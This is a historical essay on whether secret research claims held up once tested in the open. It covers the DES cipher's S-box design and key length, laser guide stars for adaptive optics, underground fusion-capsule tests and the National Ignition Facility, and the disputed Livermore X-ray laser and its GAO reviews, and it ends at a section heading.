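Coppersmith listed eight rules for the S-boxes and three for the wiring that carries their output to the next round. The rule he called S-7 limits how often the codebreaker's best bet can be right. Of the 32 pairs of inputs with any given difference, no more than eight may produce the same output difference. The bet on 0010 is right for eight pairs, the most the rule allows.

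An S-box is *active* in a given round if the two messages differ in the bits that reach it. The codebreaker has to guess right at every active box, but doesn't have to guess at inactive ones, because identical inputs give identical outputs. Each guess is right with a probability of at most 1/4. If the guesses are roughly independent, a pattern with n active S-boxes holds with a probability of at most (1/4)ⁿ.

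Most of the other rules exist to make n large. For example, if two inputs to a box differ in one bit, the outputs must differ in at least two. The wiring sends those two bits to different boxes, so a small difference spreads quickly. Coppersmith calculated that most patterns must average at least 1.6 active boxes per round. Over 12 rounds, that is about 19 active boxes, and (1/4)¹⁹ is about one in 275 billion.

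This calculation doesn't cover patterns with three neighbouring active boxes in every second round and none in between. Rule S-7 alone would let the codebreaker get past the three boxes one time in 64. IBM's team saw this weakness and added a stricter rule, S-8, for this case. With the final tables, the best such pattern gets past the three boxes with probability 7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32, or about one in 234.

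### Rediscovery in Israel

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir of the Weizmann Institute in Israel started working on differential cryptanalysis in 1988 and began publishing it in 1990. Their first attack was faster than trying every key on versions of DES with 15 rounds or fewer, but not on the real cipher, which has 16.

By 1992 Biham and Shamir had found ways to bypass the first and last few rounds, so their pattern had to hold over only 12. The pattern they used has three active boxes in every second round, so it must hold through those three boxes six times. The chance of that is (1/234)⁶, or about one in 2⁴⁷·², which matches their estimate that the attack needs 2⁴⁷·² chosen messages.

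DES has 2⁵⁶ keys, about 450 times the number of chosen messages the attack needs. Coppersmith rightly objected that this comparison makes the attack look more practical than it is. A codebreaker can try keys on his own computers, but the machine he is attacking has to encrypt the chosen messages. These total more than 10¹⁵ bytes, which would take about 41 years to encrypt at a million bytes per second.

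Biham and Shamir also tried altering the cipher, and almost every change they made weakened it, even putting the same eight S-boxes in a different order. This is the best evidence that the designers knew of the attack, because it doesn't depend on anybody's word. The tables had been public since 1975, so neither IBM nor the NSA could have adjusted them later to support the claim, and designers who knew nothing of the attack are very unlikely to have chosen such tables by luck.

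Coppersmith's account would be weaker evidence without that test, because he wrote it after the attack had become public and admitted to strong opinions about DES. But his rules can be checked against the tables, and the Stanford group had worked out several of them in 1976 without knowing what they were for. The evidence confirms the claim that the secret reasons made the cipher stronger. The secret researchers were about 16 years ahead of the open literature on this technique, a much longer lead than GCHQ had on public-key encryption.

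### Did the NSA know first?

Coppersmith writes that the IBM team knew the technique, which they called the "T attack", by 1974. After talks with the NSA, they kept it secret because it worked against many ciphers and publishing it would have lost the United States an advantage over other countries. The agency clearly knew about the attack after those talks, but it is harder to establish whether it knew before IBM's discovery.

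Levy says that the NSA already knew the method, which it held closely, and was dismayed to find that IBM had rediscovered it. But he writes "apparently" and names no source for this. Tuchman and the other IBM staff he interviewed could describe how the NSA reacted, but under the briefing rules they would not have heard what the agency already knew.

Richard "Dickie" George is a better witness. He served on one of the NSA teams that evaluated DES in the 1970s, and later became technical director of the part of the agency that protects American communications. The abstract of his 2011 talk, *NSA's Role in the Development of DES*, states that IBM's submission needed changes before it could become the standard, and that the NSA and IBM worked on them together. Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) quotes him as saying "We had to change the S-boxes", to make them withstand practical attacks.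 If he is right, somebody at the agency must have known an attack that the original S-boxes couldn't resist.

George had spent a year going through documents from the time, which makes his account more credible. But the report of his talk doesn't include the attack's name or the date the NSA discovered it, and IBM might have pointed it out. His account also conflicts with Levy's, in which IBM found the weakness and redesigned the tables itself. George admitted that the NSA teams' notes did not all agree.

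Other evidence carries almost no weight. Farquhar (2008), in *How far is the NSA ahead of the public crypto community?*, recalls asking an officer of Australia's signals-intelligence agency what the allied agencies called the technique. The officer thought about it and declined to answer, but someone sworn to secrecy would probably have declined whether or not the agencies had a name for it.

The NSA probably knew about differential cryptanalysis before IBM did, given how many codebreakers it employed and how quickly it saw the need for secrecy. But nobody has produced a dated document that shows this, so the claim remains unresolved. The evidence that IBM knew by 1974 is much stronger.

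### An attack the designers missed

In 1993 the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui found another way to attack DES, *linear cryptanalysis*. It exploits groups of bits that agree more or less often than they would by chance. In the published table for the fifth S-box, for example, the second input bit equals the XOR of all four output bits for only 12 of the 64 possible inputs. If they were unrelated, they would be equal for about 32.

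That imbalance reveals information about the key. The bit entering the table is a message bit XORed with a key bit. If the key bit is 0, the message bit matches the XOR of the outputs in 12 cases out of 64, and if the key bit is 1, it matches in the other 52. Someone with enough examples could soon tell which value the key bit has. Over 16 rounds the imbalance becomes very small, so the attack on the full cipher needs a great deal of text.

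Coppersmith estimated that the attack needed about 10¹⁴ characters of text, roughly a tenth of what Biham and Shamir needed. The codebreaker also doesn't have to choose the messages, but he must know what they said. Coppersmith still thought the attack was impractical and harder than trying every key.

IBM's rules gave only partial protection. Rule S-2 required that no single output bit be too close to an XOR of input bits. A stronger rule would have also covered combinations of output bits, such as the four in the fifth S-box, but as far as Coppersmith could remember, IBM had no such rule. For future ciphers, he recommended adding this rule and using larger S-boxes, which would not have fitted on a chip in 1974.

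The NSA may have missed linear cryptanalysis too, even though the designers of DES had anticipated an earlier major discovery by outsiders. George said that one of the agency's two goals was to make sure nothing worked better than trying every key. In the secret 1981 lectures that support GCHQ's story, an NSA lecturer told colleagues that the agency still saw no other way to break DES. Perhaps the agency knew about the attack and thought it too impractical to count, but there is no evidence of that.

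### The 56-bit key

Critics also complained that the key was too short, which they could judge without any secret information. Anyone who has a message in both plain and encrypted form can try every possible key until one fits, and each bit removed from the key halves the work. The best-known version of Lucifer had a 128-bit key. In May 1975, two months after the cipher appeared in the Federal Register, Diffie told NBS that a 56-bit key was barely adequate and suggested doubling its length.

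The two sides disagreed widely about the cost of a machine to do this. Schneier's *Applied Cryptography* records that Diffie and Hellman estimated $20 million for a machine that could find a key in a day. NBS told Hellman that the search would take 91 years. Hellman then challenged an IBM executive to check the figures, and recalls being told that IBM's were close to his own.

| Date | Who made the estimate or built the machine | Cost | Time to search for a key |
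|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–77 | Diffie and Hellman | $20 million | 1 day |
| 1976 | Most participants at the first NBS workshop | $10–12 million | 6 months to 10 years |
| 1976 | One participant, for a machine built by 1990 | $72 million | 1 day |
| 1981 | Diffie | $50 million | 2 days |
| 1993 | Michael Wiener | $1 million | 3.5 hours on average |
| 1998 | Electronic Frontier Foundation | Under $250,000 | Under 3 days |

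Diffie and Hellman were probably too optimistic about the technology of the 1970s, and Diffie's later estimate was higher. But they also predicted that DES would be totally insecure by 1990, and they were nearly right. The 1993 estimate in Schneier's book was for a machine that had been designed but not built. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a real one.

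Tuchman told Levy that the NSA had nothing to do with the length of the key. He said that a 64-bit key suited the chip and that an internal IBM rule reserved eight of those bits for checking errors, which left 56. Alan Konheim, who led IBM's mathematicians on the project, didn't believe this. He thought 56 was an unnatural number and that the government must have asked for it.

Konheim was right. Johnson writes in *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, an internal NSA history now partly declassified, that the agency tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that they compromised on 56. Compared with a 64-bit key, a 56-bit key is 256 times easier to search for, and a 48-bit key would have been 65,536 times easier.

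According to the same history, the NSA also helped strengthen the S-boxes and protect the cipher against every attack except trying all the keys. The two policies fit together because only someone who can afford to try all the keys can break a cipher with no shortcuts, and the key's length determines the cost of that search. Inman more or less confirmed this in Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), saying that the aim had been to protect people and companies against anyone except a country with a dedicated codebreaking effort.

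### What the public was told

Tuchman's assurance to reporters in the 1970s that there was no trap door has held up well. Outsiders have studied the cipher for decades without finding one, and the 1981 lecturer had little reason to mislead his own colleagues when he told them there was no shortcut. He would not say whether the agency could break DES, telling them, "I don't know; if I did I wouldn't tell you." Tuchman also said that the NSA had not modified the algorithm, which is hard to reconcile with George's account of the S-boxes.

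The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had seen classified evidence, and its summary was accurate in parts but misleading as a whole. The committee disclosed that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" and had helped indirectly with the S-boxes. The next sentence said that the agency "did not tamper with the design of the algorithm in any way" and that IBM had made all the relevant decisions. A careful reader could have inferred that the NSA had influenced the key size, but not that it had asked for 48 bits.

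Inman's denial held up less well. According to Stanford Magazine, he said in a 1979 speech that it was "totally false" that the NSA had intervened in the development of DES and tampered with it to weaken it. As a statement about the whole cipher, this is refuted, because the agency had intervened and the shorter key made the cipher weaker. Inman might have meant only that nobody had sabotaged the S-boxes, but he didn't say so, and his critics had complained most about the key.

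Critics of DES were right that its key was too short, which they could judge because the length was public. They were wrong about the S-boxes, because the design rules were secret and they had to guess at the reasons for them. IBM and the NSA had told the truth about the S-boxes, but the NSA's director misled the public about the weakness of the key. Someone deciding in 1979 whether to trust DES should have worried more about the 56-bit key than about the missing design rules.

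## Secret physics results repeated in the open

Outsiders could test the S-boxes because the tables were public, although the reasons for them were secret. In physics, outsiders may be able to test even a completely secret result by running the same experiment for their own reasons. Astronomers did this with American military research on telescopes in the 1980s. A secret fusion programme of the same period, Halite-Centurion, was much harder to repeat because its experiments used nuclear explosions. The nearest open equivalent did not succeed until the 2020s.

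### How a laser makes a star

Starlight reaches the top of the atmosphere in flat waves. Pockets of warmer and cooler air slow some parts of each wave more than others, so the waves reach the ground distorted in a pattern that changes every few milliseconds. In visible light, a 10-metre telescope should be able to separate points 12 thousandths of an arcsecond apart (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). But according to Physics Today's *Making Stars to See Stars* (1992), the real figure was 50 times worse even in the best conditions. Robert Fugate, who led the US Air Force's work on the problem, told the magazine that an 8-metre telescope had no better resolution than "a guy in the backyard with an amateur telescope".

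In 1953 the astronomer Horace Babcock proposed a technique, now called *adaptive optics*, for correcting the blur that air causes in telescope images. The telescope collects light from a bright star close to the object the astronomer wants to see. A sensor splits this light into patches and measures how far the star's image has shifted in each, which shows how the air has tilted that part of the light wave. A computer then bends a flexible mirror into the shape that cancels the distortion. Light from the object has come through nearly the same air, so the mirror sharpens its image too.

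Few objects have a bright enough star nearby, so in visible light this method could fully correct less than 1 per cent of the sky. In 1981 Julius Feinleib, of a small Massachusetts company, suggested making an artificial star with a laser, in a classified proposal to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. When a laser is focused a few kilometres up, air molecules scatter some of its light back, giving the telescope a bright spot wherever the operator points the laser. The Pentagon wanted sharp pictures of objects in space and a way to keep beam weapons focused as they fired up through the air.

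Light from such a low beacon spreads out in a cone, so the light reaching the edge of the mirror has passed through different air from the starlight. David Fried, who developed the theory, found that this error grows as the mirror's diameter to the power 5/3, so doubling the diameter roughly triples the error. A higher beacon would help, but raising it from 10 to 20 kilometres takes 16 times the laser power for the same brightness.

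In 1982 William Happer, a Princeton physicist, proposed a way round this in a classified report for Jason, a group of scientists who advise the government on defence. A laser tuned to sodium's yellow light, at 589 nanometres, can light up a thin layer of sodium atoms 90 to 100 kilometres up, far above the air that causes most of the blurring. The glowing atoms form a beacon more than 10,000 times brighter than the same laser could produce at that height by ordinary scattering. This was obviously useful for astronomy, and Fugate says some people at the Jason meeting regretted that they couldn't tell astronomers about it.

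### What the military measured and astronomers repeated

In 1983 Fugate's group at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico pointed a laser almost exactly at the Pole Star and measured the air's distortion twice, once with the star's light and once with the laser's. The two measurements differed by about as much as Fried's theory predicted. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory did a similar test with a sodium beacon in December 1984, but the beacon was so faint that the sensor could use only two patches.

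Neither experiment included a flexible mirror. Charles Primmerman's group at Lincoln Laboratory used one in August 1988, on a 60-centimetre telescope in Hawaii. They measured the improvement with the *Strehl ratio*, the peak brightness of a star's image divided by the peak a perfect telescope would give. The corrected images reached 0.46, about ten times the uncorrected figure. In February 1989 Fugate's group corrected images continuously on a 1.5-metre telescope and made them about ten times sharper.

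Renaud Foy and Antoine Labeyrie, working in France, independently proposed laser guide stars in an open journal in 1985. Laird Thompson and Chet Gardner of the University of Illinois made a sodium beacon in January 1987, but they couldn't focus it well enough to measure how the air distorted light, and then went two years without funding. Thompson was still working towards that measurement when the Pentagon released its results in May 1991. The secret researchers were about four years ahead on the idea and more than seven years ahead on the measurement.

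The astronomers were a major reason for the release. The military researchers knew that outsiders were about to redo much of their work, and Fugate says they didn't want taxpayers to pay for it twice. The Cold War was also ending, and the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defence programme, had cancelled its ground-based laser. In an interview for Web of Stories, the physicist Freeman Dyson credits Claire Max, a Livermore scientist and Jason member, with pushing for declassification.

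In *Revolutionary Imaging*, the Air Force historian Duffner describes Fugate's announcement to nearly 400 people at an astronomy conference in Seattle. Fugate showed a double star that was invisible in the uncorrected picture and clear in the corrected one. Duffner puts the improvement at more than 25 times but doesn't say what was measured, so the tenfold figures are safer to use. That September, *Nature* published *Measurement of atmospheric wavefront distortion using scattered light from a laser guide-star* (Fugate, Fried and colleagues, 1991) and a paper by Primmerman's group on the corrected images.

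Later figures from Fugate's site are also good. *Laser guide star adaptive optics* reports a best Strehl ratio of 0.48 with a laser beacon and 0.64 with a real star, so the laser was a fairly good substitute. The images were 0.13 arcseconds wide, close to the theoretical limit of about 0.12 for a 1.5-metre mirror at that wavelength.

Astronomers started using the work almost immediately. A University of Chicago group made focused sodium beacons in June 1991. It expected to take over a flexible-mirror system built for a missile-defence experiment on the space shuttle. The European Southern Observatory gave its laser project higher priority because the released results showed that the method worked. Max's group at Livermore adapted a powerful laser designed to separate uranium.

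By early 1992, nobody had achieved continuous correction with a sodium beacon, so Happer's version was still a promising design supported only by a crude measurement. Astronomers later got it working, and sodium beacons now serve telescopes 8 to 10 metres across. Telescopes with laser beacons still need a real star, because the air deflects the beam equally on the way up and down, which hides any overall shift of the image. But the star used to measure that shift can be much fainter than the one needed without a beacon.

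Astronomers have confirmed the physics behind the secret research on laser guide stars by building their own systems. The dates of that research come mostly from the Defense Department.

### Fusion in a capsule

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The fuel has to be extremely hot, and hot fuel flies apart, so most of it may escape before it burns. Lindl (1995), in *Development of the indirect-drive approach to inertial confinement fusion*, gives an approximate formula for the fraction that burns:

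fraction burned = ρr / (ρr + 6)

Here ρ is the density of the fuel in grams per cubic centimetre and r is its radius in centimetres. To burn a third of the fuel, ρr must be 3. At the density of liquid hydrogen fuel, that takes a 2.5-kilogram ball, which would explode with the force of 70,000 tons of TNT. If the fuel is compressed to 400 grams per cubic centimetre, 5 milligrams is enough, and it explodes with the force of about 140 kilograms of TNT, which a strong chamber can contain.

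In Livermore's favoured method, laser beams enter a small metal can, or *hohlraum*, and heat its walls until they give off X-rays. The X-rays boil away the outer layer of a fuel capsule inside the can, and the recoil drives the rest of the capsule inwards. The capsule must stay almost perfectly round as it shrinks to about a thirtieth of its original radius, so the X-rays have to be even to within 1 or 2 per cent. Only a small spot at the centre, with 2 to 5 per cent of the fuel, has to get hot enough to start burning. *Ignition* happens when the burning spreads from there into the surrounding fuel.

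In the 1980s no laser was powerful enough to do this. But nuclear bombs produce plenty of X-rays, and a capsule responds to X-rays in much the same way whatever their source. From 1978 to 1988, Livermore's Halite programme and Los Alamos's Centurion programme put capsules near nuclear explosions under the Nevada desert.

### The announcement and the argument over energy

In September 1987 Sheldon Kahalas, who ran the Energy Department's programme, told a conference at Princeton that Centurion-Halite had reached a "historical turning point", but he refused to elaborate. Six months later, *Secret Advance in Nuclear Fusion Spurs a Dispute Among Scientists* (Broad, 1988), a *New York Times* report based on anonymous officials, said that a capsule had ignited about two years earlier, after years of failures. Ignition had taken more energy than expected, and later tests at lower energy had failed.

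Public statements from the time of that success gave no hint of it. Happer had just chaired a National Academy of Sciences review of the fusion programme, which ranked the secret tests as the top priority. In August 1986 Physics Today's *Committee reviews DOE inertial-confinement fusion program* quoted him as saying that researchers first had to show "that the thing can be done at all". He may have meant with a laser, or he may not have known about the success or been free to mention it, and readers couldn't tell which.

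Scientists who knew about the tests disagreed about how much energy a laser would need. Some told Broad that it would take about 100 megajoules (MJ) to match the successful test, but William Hogan of Livermore said the same secret data showed 5 to 10 MJ would be enough. Leonardo Mascheroni, a Los Alamos physicist, wanted to build a laser of about 100 MJ, powered by hydrogen and fluorine. Eight colleagues reviewed the idea and recommended a year's study, but the laboratory's managers stopped the work and laid him off.

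| Date | Source of the figure | Laser energy for ignition |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | John Nuckolls of Livermore | As little as 0.001 MJ |
| Late 1970s | Livermore's early plans for its Nova laser | 0.2 MJ |
| 1986 | National Academy of Sciences review | Possibly as high as 10 MJ |
| 1988 | Hogan | 5–10 MJ |
| 1988 | Some scientists familiar with the secret tests | About 100 MJ |
| 1990 | Livermore's proposal for a new laser | 1–2 MJ |
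| 2022 | Experiment at the National Ignition Facility | 2.05 MJ |

The early energy estimates were so low mainly because physicists expected to drive the capsule inwards faster than proved possible. According to Lindl, the energy needed falls roughly as the fifth power of the speed, so a capsule moving four times as fast needs about a thousandth of the energy. Later work showed that unstable shells and overly intense laser light limit the speed to 300 or 400 kilometres per second.

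A second academy committee, again including Happer, examined the dispute. The National Research Council's *Second Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1990) found that the underground tests had shown "qualitatively that the basic concept behind ICF [inertial confinement fusion] is sound". The committee backed Livermore's proposal and thought ignition was possible by the end of the decade. It also advised against more underground tests unless the budget grew substantially. The remaining doubts were about how evenly the capsule would collapse, how far its layers would mix and how the laser would interact with the hot gas in the hohlraum, and the committee thought laboratory experiments were a better way to study these.

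In 1995 Lindl, a Livermore physicist, made the stronger claim that the tests had put to rest "fundamental questions about the basic feasibility of achieving high gain". *Gain* is the fusion energy released divided by the laser energy delivered, and Lindl thought most applications would need a gain of 30 to 100 or more. He cited the committee's review, but the committee's final report was more cautious.

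Outsiders had some reason to be sceptical, since Livermore had also made claims for its X-ray laser that its data didn't support. In *Unresolved Issues Related to the National Ignition Facility*, written for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, Cochran and Paine argued that the government was rushing to build the new laser. They pointed out that the underground capsules were large and differed from those planned for the laser, and that nobody had measured how uneven the X-rays were from moment to moment. These were good objections, and they concerned the same problems that the committee said the bomb tests had left open.

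### The National Ignition Facility

Livermore built the National Ignition Facility, a 192-beam laser, and aimed to achieve ignition by 30 September 2012, but missed that date by years. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Inertial Confinement Fusion Targets* (2013) reported that no laser target had yet ignited or broken even. In August 2021, a shot released more than 1.3 MJ, which Nuclear News' *National Ignition Facility experiment achieves record-breaking yield* (2021) described as 25 times the 2018 record.

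On 5 December 2022, NIF put 2.05 MJ of laser light into a target and got about 3.15 MJ out. Abu-Shawareb (2024) gives the gain as 1.5 and calls this the first laboratory experiment to exceed breakeven. The 2021 shot had already met a physical test for ignition, because the fuel heated itself faster than it lost heat, but it didn't release more energy than the laser supplied. These energy figures exclude the electricity that powers the laser, which is more than 100 times the laser energy.

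The highest yield Livermore has reported is 8.6 MJ from 2.08 MJ of laser light, a gain of 4.13, on 7 April 2025. The shot repeated a design that had previously produced about 5 MJ. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Record-Breaking Fusion Experiments* (2026) attributes the increase to a better-made target and improved laser delivery. If small imperfections can matter that much, success with a powerful bomb could be a poor guide to how hard fusion would be with a laser. Damage to the optics has since forced a temporary limit on the laser's energy, according to Brunton's *National Ignition Facility Update* (2026).

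NIF confirms the general claim that X-rays can ignite a small capsule without a bomb. It also settles the argument over energy, since 2 MJ was enough. The people who expected 100 MJ may have described the secret test correctly, but one capsule igniting at high energy doesn't show that every design needs that much. The committee's forecast was about right on energy but off by more than 20 years on the date. Lindl's claim about high gain is still unresolved, because NIF's gain of 4 is far short of 30.

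NIF's lasers ignited a capsule in 2022, but they could have done so even if every capsule in the underground bomb tests had failed, so NIF's result doesn't show what happened in those tests. Mascheroni has said that 80 per cent of the test capsules failed and that Livermore's computer code didn't predict the failures. He had lost his job in the dispute, so he wasn't a neutral witness. But his figure implies that some capsules ignited, and a critic had little reason to concede that if it was false. The secret ignition was therefore probably real, though its size and reliability remain unresolved.

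The 1990 committee complained that secrecy limited the number and variety of people who could criticise the research. The Energy Department declassified parts of the laser work in December 1993, according to Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994). The department has not released the detailed results of the bomb tests, so only people with clearance can compare them with NIF's results.

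## The X-ray laser and remote viewing under outside review

Outsiders with clearance did examine another secret Livermore project from the same years, the X-ray laser. Government auditors reviewed it twice and a panel of physicists once while the work was still going on. We can judge those reviews by the project's later history. In 1995 outside experts also reviewed a secret US government programme that had tried for more than 20 years to use psychics as spies.

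### A laser powered by a bomb

A laser amplifies light by sending it through atoms that already hold extra energy. The passing light makes them release that energy as more light of the same wavelength, travelling in the same direction. This is hard to do with X-rays because the atoms lose their energy almost immediately. Hecht gives a rule of thumb that the Livermore physicists George Chapline and Lowell Wood published in 1975:

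lifetime in seconds ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ × (wavelength in ångströms)²

The leaked account of the 1980 test gave the wavelength as 1.4 nanometres, or 14 ångströms, so an atom would have held its energy for only about 0.2 trillionths of a second. The laser's power source has to replace the energy as fast as the atoms lose it. A nuclear bomb can do this, and according to Chapline the explosion kept the laser going for nanoseconds, thousands of times longer than any one atom held its energy.

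There were also no suitable mirrors for X-rays, so the light had to build up in a single pass along a thin rod instead of bouncing back and forth as it does in most lasers. In the weapon, which Livermore called Excalibur, one bomb would have powered about 50 rods, each 1 to 2.5 metres long and aimed at a different missile. The rods would have fired just before the explosion destroyed them.

The most important figure was the laser's *brightness*, which is its power divided by the solid angle over which the beam spreads. A laboratory X-ray laser at Princeton had a spread of five thousandths of a radian, or about 0.3 degrees. Hecht calls this impressively small, but a beam like that would be 5 kilometres wide at a distance of 1,000 kilometres.

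The instruments in Livermore's nuclear tests of the laser often failed. An equipment failure spoiled the first attempt, in 1978. A test in 1980 succeeded, but the sensors failed in March 1983. Another test, on 16 December 1983, seemed to go well.

### Teller's letters and Woodruff's corrections

Six days later Teller wrote to George Keyworth, President Reagan's science adviser. According to GAO, he told Keyworth that three measurements from the test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Teller later explained that, as a theoretical physicist, he thought the basic question was whether anyone could make an X-ray laser at all, and that only engineering remained once the test had answered it.

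Roy Woodruff, the Livermore associate director responsible for the work, drafted a correction. He wanted to make the weaker claim that the results were in "solid qualitative agreement" with the predictions. He also wanted to tell Keyworth that many physics questions were still open and that nobody had established a military use. Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, preferred that he not send it. Batzel told GAO that Keyworth was a knowledgeable physicist who had attended briefings on the laser and knew Teller to be a "technical optimist".

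By December 1984 Teller was promoting a newer design, Super-Excalibur, which was meant to be much brighter. Livermore had begun experiments on some components, but the design was mainly theoretical. The desk-sized module that Teller described to the arms negotiator, Paul Nitze, was based on this design. In a letter to Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, Teller wrote that with moderate support and considerable luck the idea might "be accomplished in principle" within a few years.

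Woodruff's draft reply to Nitze, dated 31 January 1985, was much gloomier. At the current level of funding, he wrote, even the original Excalibur would not reach its brightness goal that century. About $150 million a year might get it there, but a complete weapon would then take several more years and several billion dollars. He wrote that a weapon like the one Teller had described was "not impossible, but very unlikely."

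Batzel held this letter back too. He told GAO that nothing in Teller's letters violated the laws of physics and that they contained many qualifiers. He had no problem with what Woodruff wrote about the laser, but didn't want him asking Nitze for money, because budget requests were supposed to go through the Energy Department. He suggested that Woodruff make his points in person. The objection about money was reasonable, but Batzel could have cut the few sentences about money and sent the rest.

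Woodruff did see Nitze for about two hours that February and went through Teller's letter in detail, but he left nothing in writing. Nitze had Teller's claims on paper but had to rely on memory for Woodruff's corrections. Woodruff never discussed the laser with McFarlane.

In April 1985 Wood briefed William Casey, the director of the CIA, and the agency's general counsel. Wood listed five things he said the nuclear tests had achieved, and Woodruff disputed two of them, the laser's energy and efficiency. Woodruff also objected to Wood's use of artists' drawings, which he thought made a theoretical calculation look like a reliable machine. He tried to get a meeting with Casey but failed.

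That October Woodruff asked to leave his post. In 1987 he complained to the president of the University of California, which ran the laboratory, that staying on would have lent his credibility to Teller and Wood. A group of scientists who mostly opposed missile defence gave his letter to the press. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987), a university official called the dispute "a valid difference of opinion". Woodruff would not tell the newspaper which facts were wrong, because they were classified.

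### The faulty brightness measurements

Some physicists had doubted the measurements long before the CIA briefing. Livermore measured the laser by letting its beam hit beryllium reflectors and recording the light that came off them. Soon after the December 1983 test, George Maenchen of Livermore warned that the reflectors could also glow when the bomb heated them. Nobody had calibrated the reflectors separately, so some of the light attributed to the laser might have come from the bomb.

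Los Alamos, Livermore's rival, ran its own test with a different method in August 1984 and saw little or no sign of laser light. The next year its physicists did the missing calibration and found that oxygen in the reflectors had indeed been giving off light.

GAO's *SDI Program* (1986), the first of its two reviews, reports that the Energy Department told auditors the laser pulse interacted strongly with the measuring device, which raised the question of whether the quoted power was correct. Livermore briefed the Pentagon's missile-defence office on its results in June 1985 and gave it revised figures in July. The size of the revision is still secret, so outsiders can't tell how much too high the earlier brightness readings were.

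Wood spoke to Casey about two months before Livermore revised its results. Tom Weaver, who then led the X-ray laser programme, told GAO that the laboratory believed at the time that it had reached the energy and efficiency Wood described. This is a fair defence against the charge that Wood invented his figures, but he should have mentioned the warning Maenchen had given more than a year earlier.

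After newspapers reported the problem in November 1985, members of Congress asked the Pentagon to delay the next test until Livermore had fixed its instruments. The Pentagon refused, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congressmen’s Effort to Delay Laser Test Rejected by Pentagon*. The test went ahead on 28 December with hydrogen gas in place of the beryllium. The beam's output was at most about a tenth of what theory required. In September 1986 Livermore seemed to have focused the beam, but a test the following April showed that this was also an illusion.

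According to Stars and Stripes' *Laser project zapped from SDI budget* (1992), the Energy Department's spending on nuclear-powered beam weapons peaked at $317 million in 1987, after the X-ray laser's disappointing test of December 1985. By 1992 spending had fallen to $67 million, and the missile-defence office had decided to stop contributing. Underground tests of the laser ended that year when the United States stopped all nuclear testing.

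*$7.7 billion in Star Wars projects scuttled* (Burns, 1992) described the X-ray laser project as "dead". It gave a cost of more than $1.8 billion for all nuclear-powered beam weapons, because the X-ray laser's share was classified.

Livermore probably did make an X-ray laser, but at first it overstated the laser's brightness. Teller said the laser was ready for engineering, but George Miller, who took over Woodruff's job, refuted this in 1988 when he told GAO that it had not been ready in 1983 and still wasn't.

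### The two GAO reviews

GAO's first review answered questions about the press reports from members of Congress Edward Markey and Bill Green. Its staff read classified documents and interviewed scientists between December 1985 and April 1986. They agreed with the Energy Department that the instruments had no "design flaw", so the newspapers may have used the wrong term, but they could not explain why in an unclassified report. They also confirmed that past power measurements had been inaccurate, as the newspapers had reported, and that Livermore had rearranged some of its equipment as a result.

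The department also told GAO that no reviewer had expressed major disagreement with Livermore's account of the programme. GAO said its work was too limited to give an opinion on this, but that it knew of no reason to question the answer. By then a senior manager at Los Alamos had written to Livermore doubting that anyone had demonstrated an X-ray laser. GAO either didn't know about that letter or didn't count it as a major disagreement.

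GAO had also interviewed the critics named in the press and found that they were programme participants or peer reviewers and generally supported the programme. GAO treated their objections as constructive criticism that managers were already considering. That was probably accurate, but GAO did not settle whether the criticisms were serious enough to change what Livermore told officials.

The second review, in 1988, dealt with Woodruff's complaint. GAO compared what Teller and Wood had said with what Livermore's managers, including Woodruff, had told officials through normal channels.

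| Statement by Teller or Wood | What Livermore's managers had told officials |
|---|---|
| Three test results agreed closely with predictions (December 1983) | Woodruff, January 1984: two agreed closely and the third less so |
| Excalibur could reach its brightness goal in the foreseeable future (December 1984) | Similar estimates in 1982, 1983 and 1984, assuming more money |
| Super-Excalibur might be possible within a few years (December 1984) | The same brightness goal from early 1985, but without a date |
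| One module could potentially destroy all Soviet land-based missiles (December 1984) | GAO did not check |
| The laser could have a large number of separately aimed beams (April 1985) | Similar wording from Miller earlier that month |

The record reflects less well on Woodruff than the newspaper coverage did. Two weeks after drafting his correction to Teller's first letter, he sent Keyworth and other officials a memo in which he described two of the three results as in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions. In early 1985 he circulated a draft letter inside Livermore, in which he warned that it was "much too early to sell this as anything more than a concept". GAO found that warning only in the internal draft. In the letter he sent to the Energy Department, he noted that the physics of Super-Excalibur might prove more difficult.

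But similar claims by Livermore's managers don't make Teller and Wood's claims true. The managers relied on the same faulty measurements and wanted money for the same project. GAO used the managers' statements as its standard without verifying them, and it did not decide whether either side was correct. It also left out the claim that most needed checking, the one about destroying the whole Soviet missile force. GAO's reason was that this was a possible use for something that existed mainly in theory.

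GAO also asked Livermore scientists for their opinions, and they disagreed. Most of those who answered thought achieving Super-Excalibur within a few years was conceivable or not impossible. Woodruff could have agreed, since he had also written "not impossible".

Representative Pete Stark called the review "inaccurate, misleading, and biased" and asked GAO to retract it. The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* reported that GAO refused. The agency conceded that some of the scientists might have changed their minds, but said it had verified that it reported their statements accurately. That is a good answer to anyone who thought GAO had misquoted people, but it doesn't address the more serious objection that a poll of opinions couldn't settle whether Teller's statements were true.

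The Scientist also said GAO had concluded that Teller's letters were "not unwarranted at the time", although GAO had explicitly declined to judge them. In another of its *National Lab Briefs*, The Scientist reported that a congressional committee was looking into allegations that GAO had "whitewashed" the affair.

The Energy Department had already commissioned two inquiries in 1987, one by John Foster, a former director of Livermore. Officials who had received Teller's and Wood's presentations told Foster they didn't feel misled. Casey, who had heard the incorrect test results, isn't among the officials GAO lists.

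In July 1988, soon after GAO published its second review, Energy Secretary John Herrington visited Livermore. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*, he told reporters that Woodruff's criticism had damaged the laboratory and the project. He said he favoured freedom of expression inside the laboratory, but Woodruff had already tried internally to get his corrections sent and failed.

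### The physicists' study

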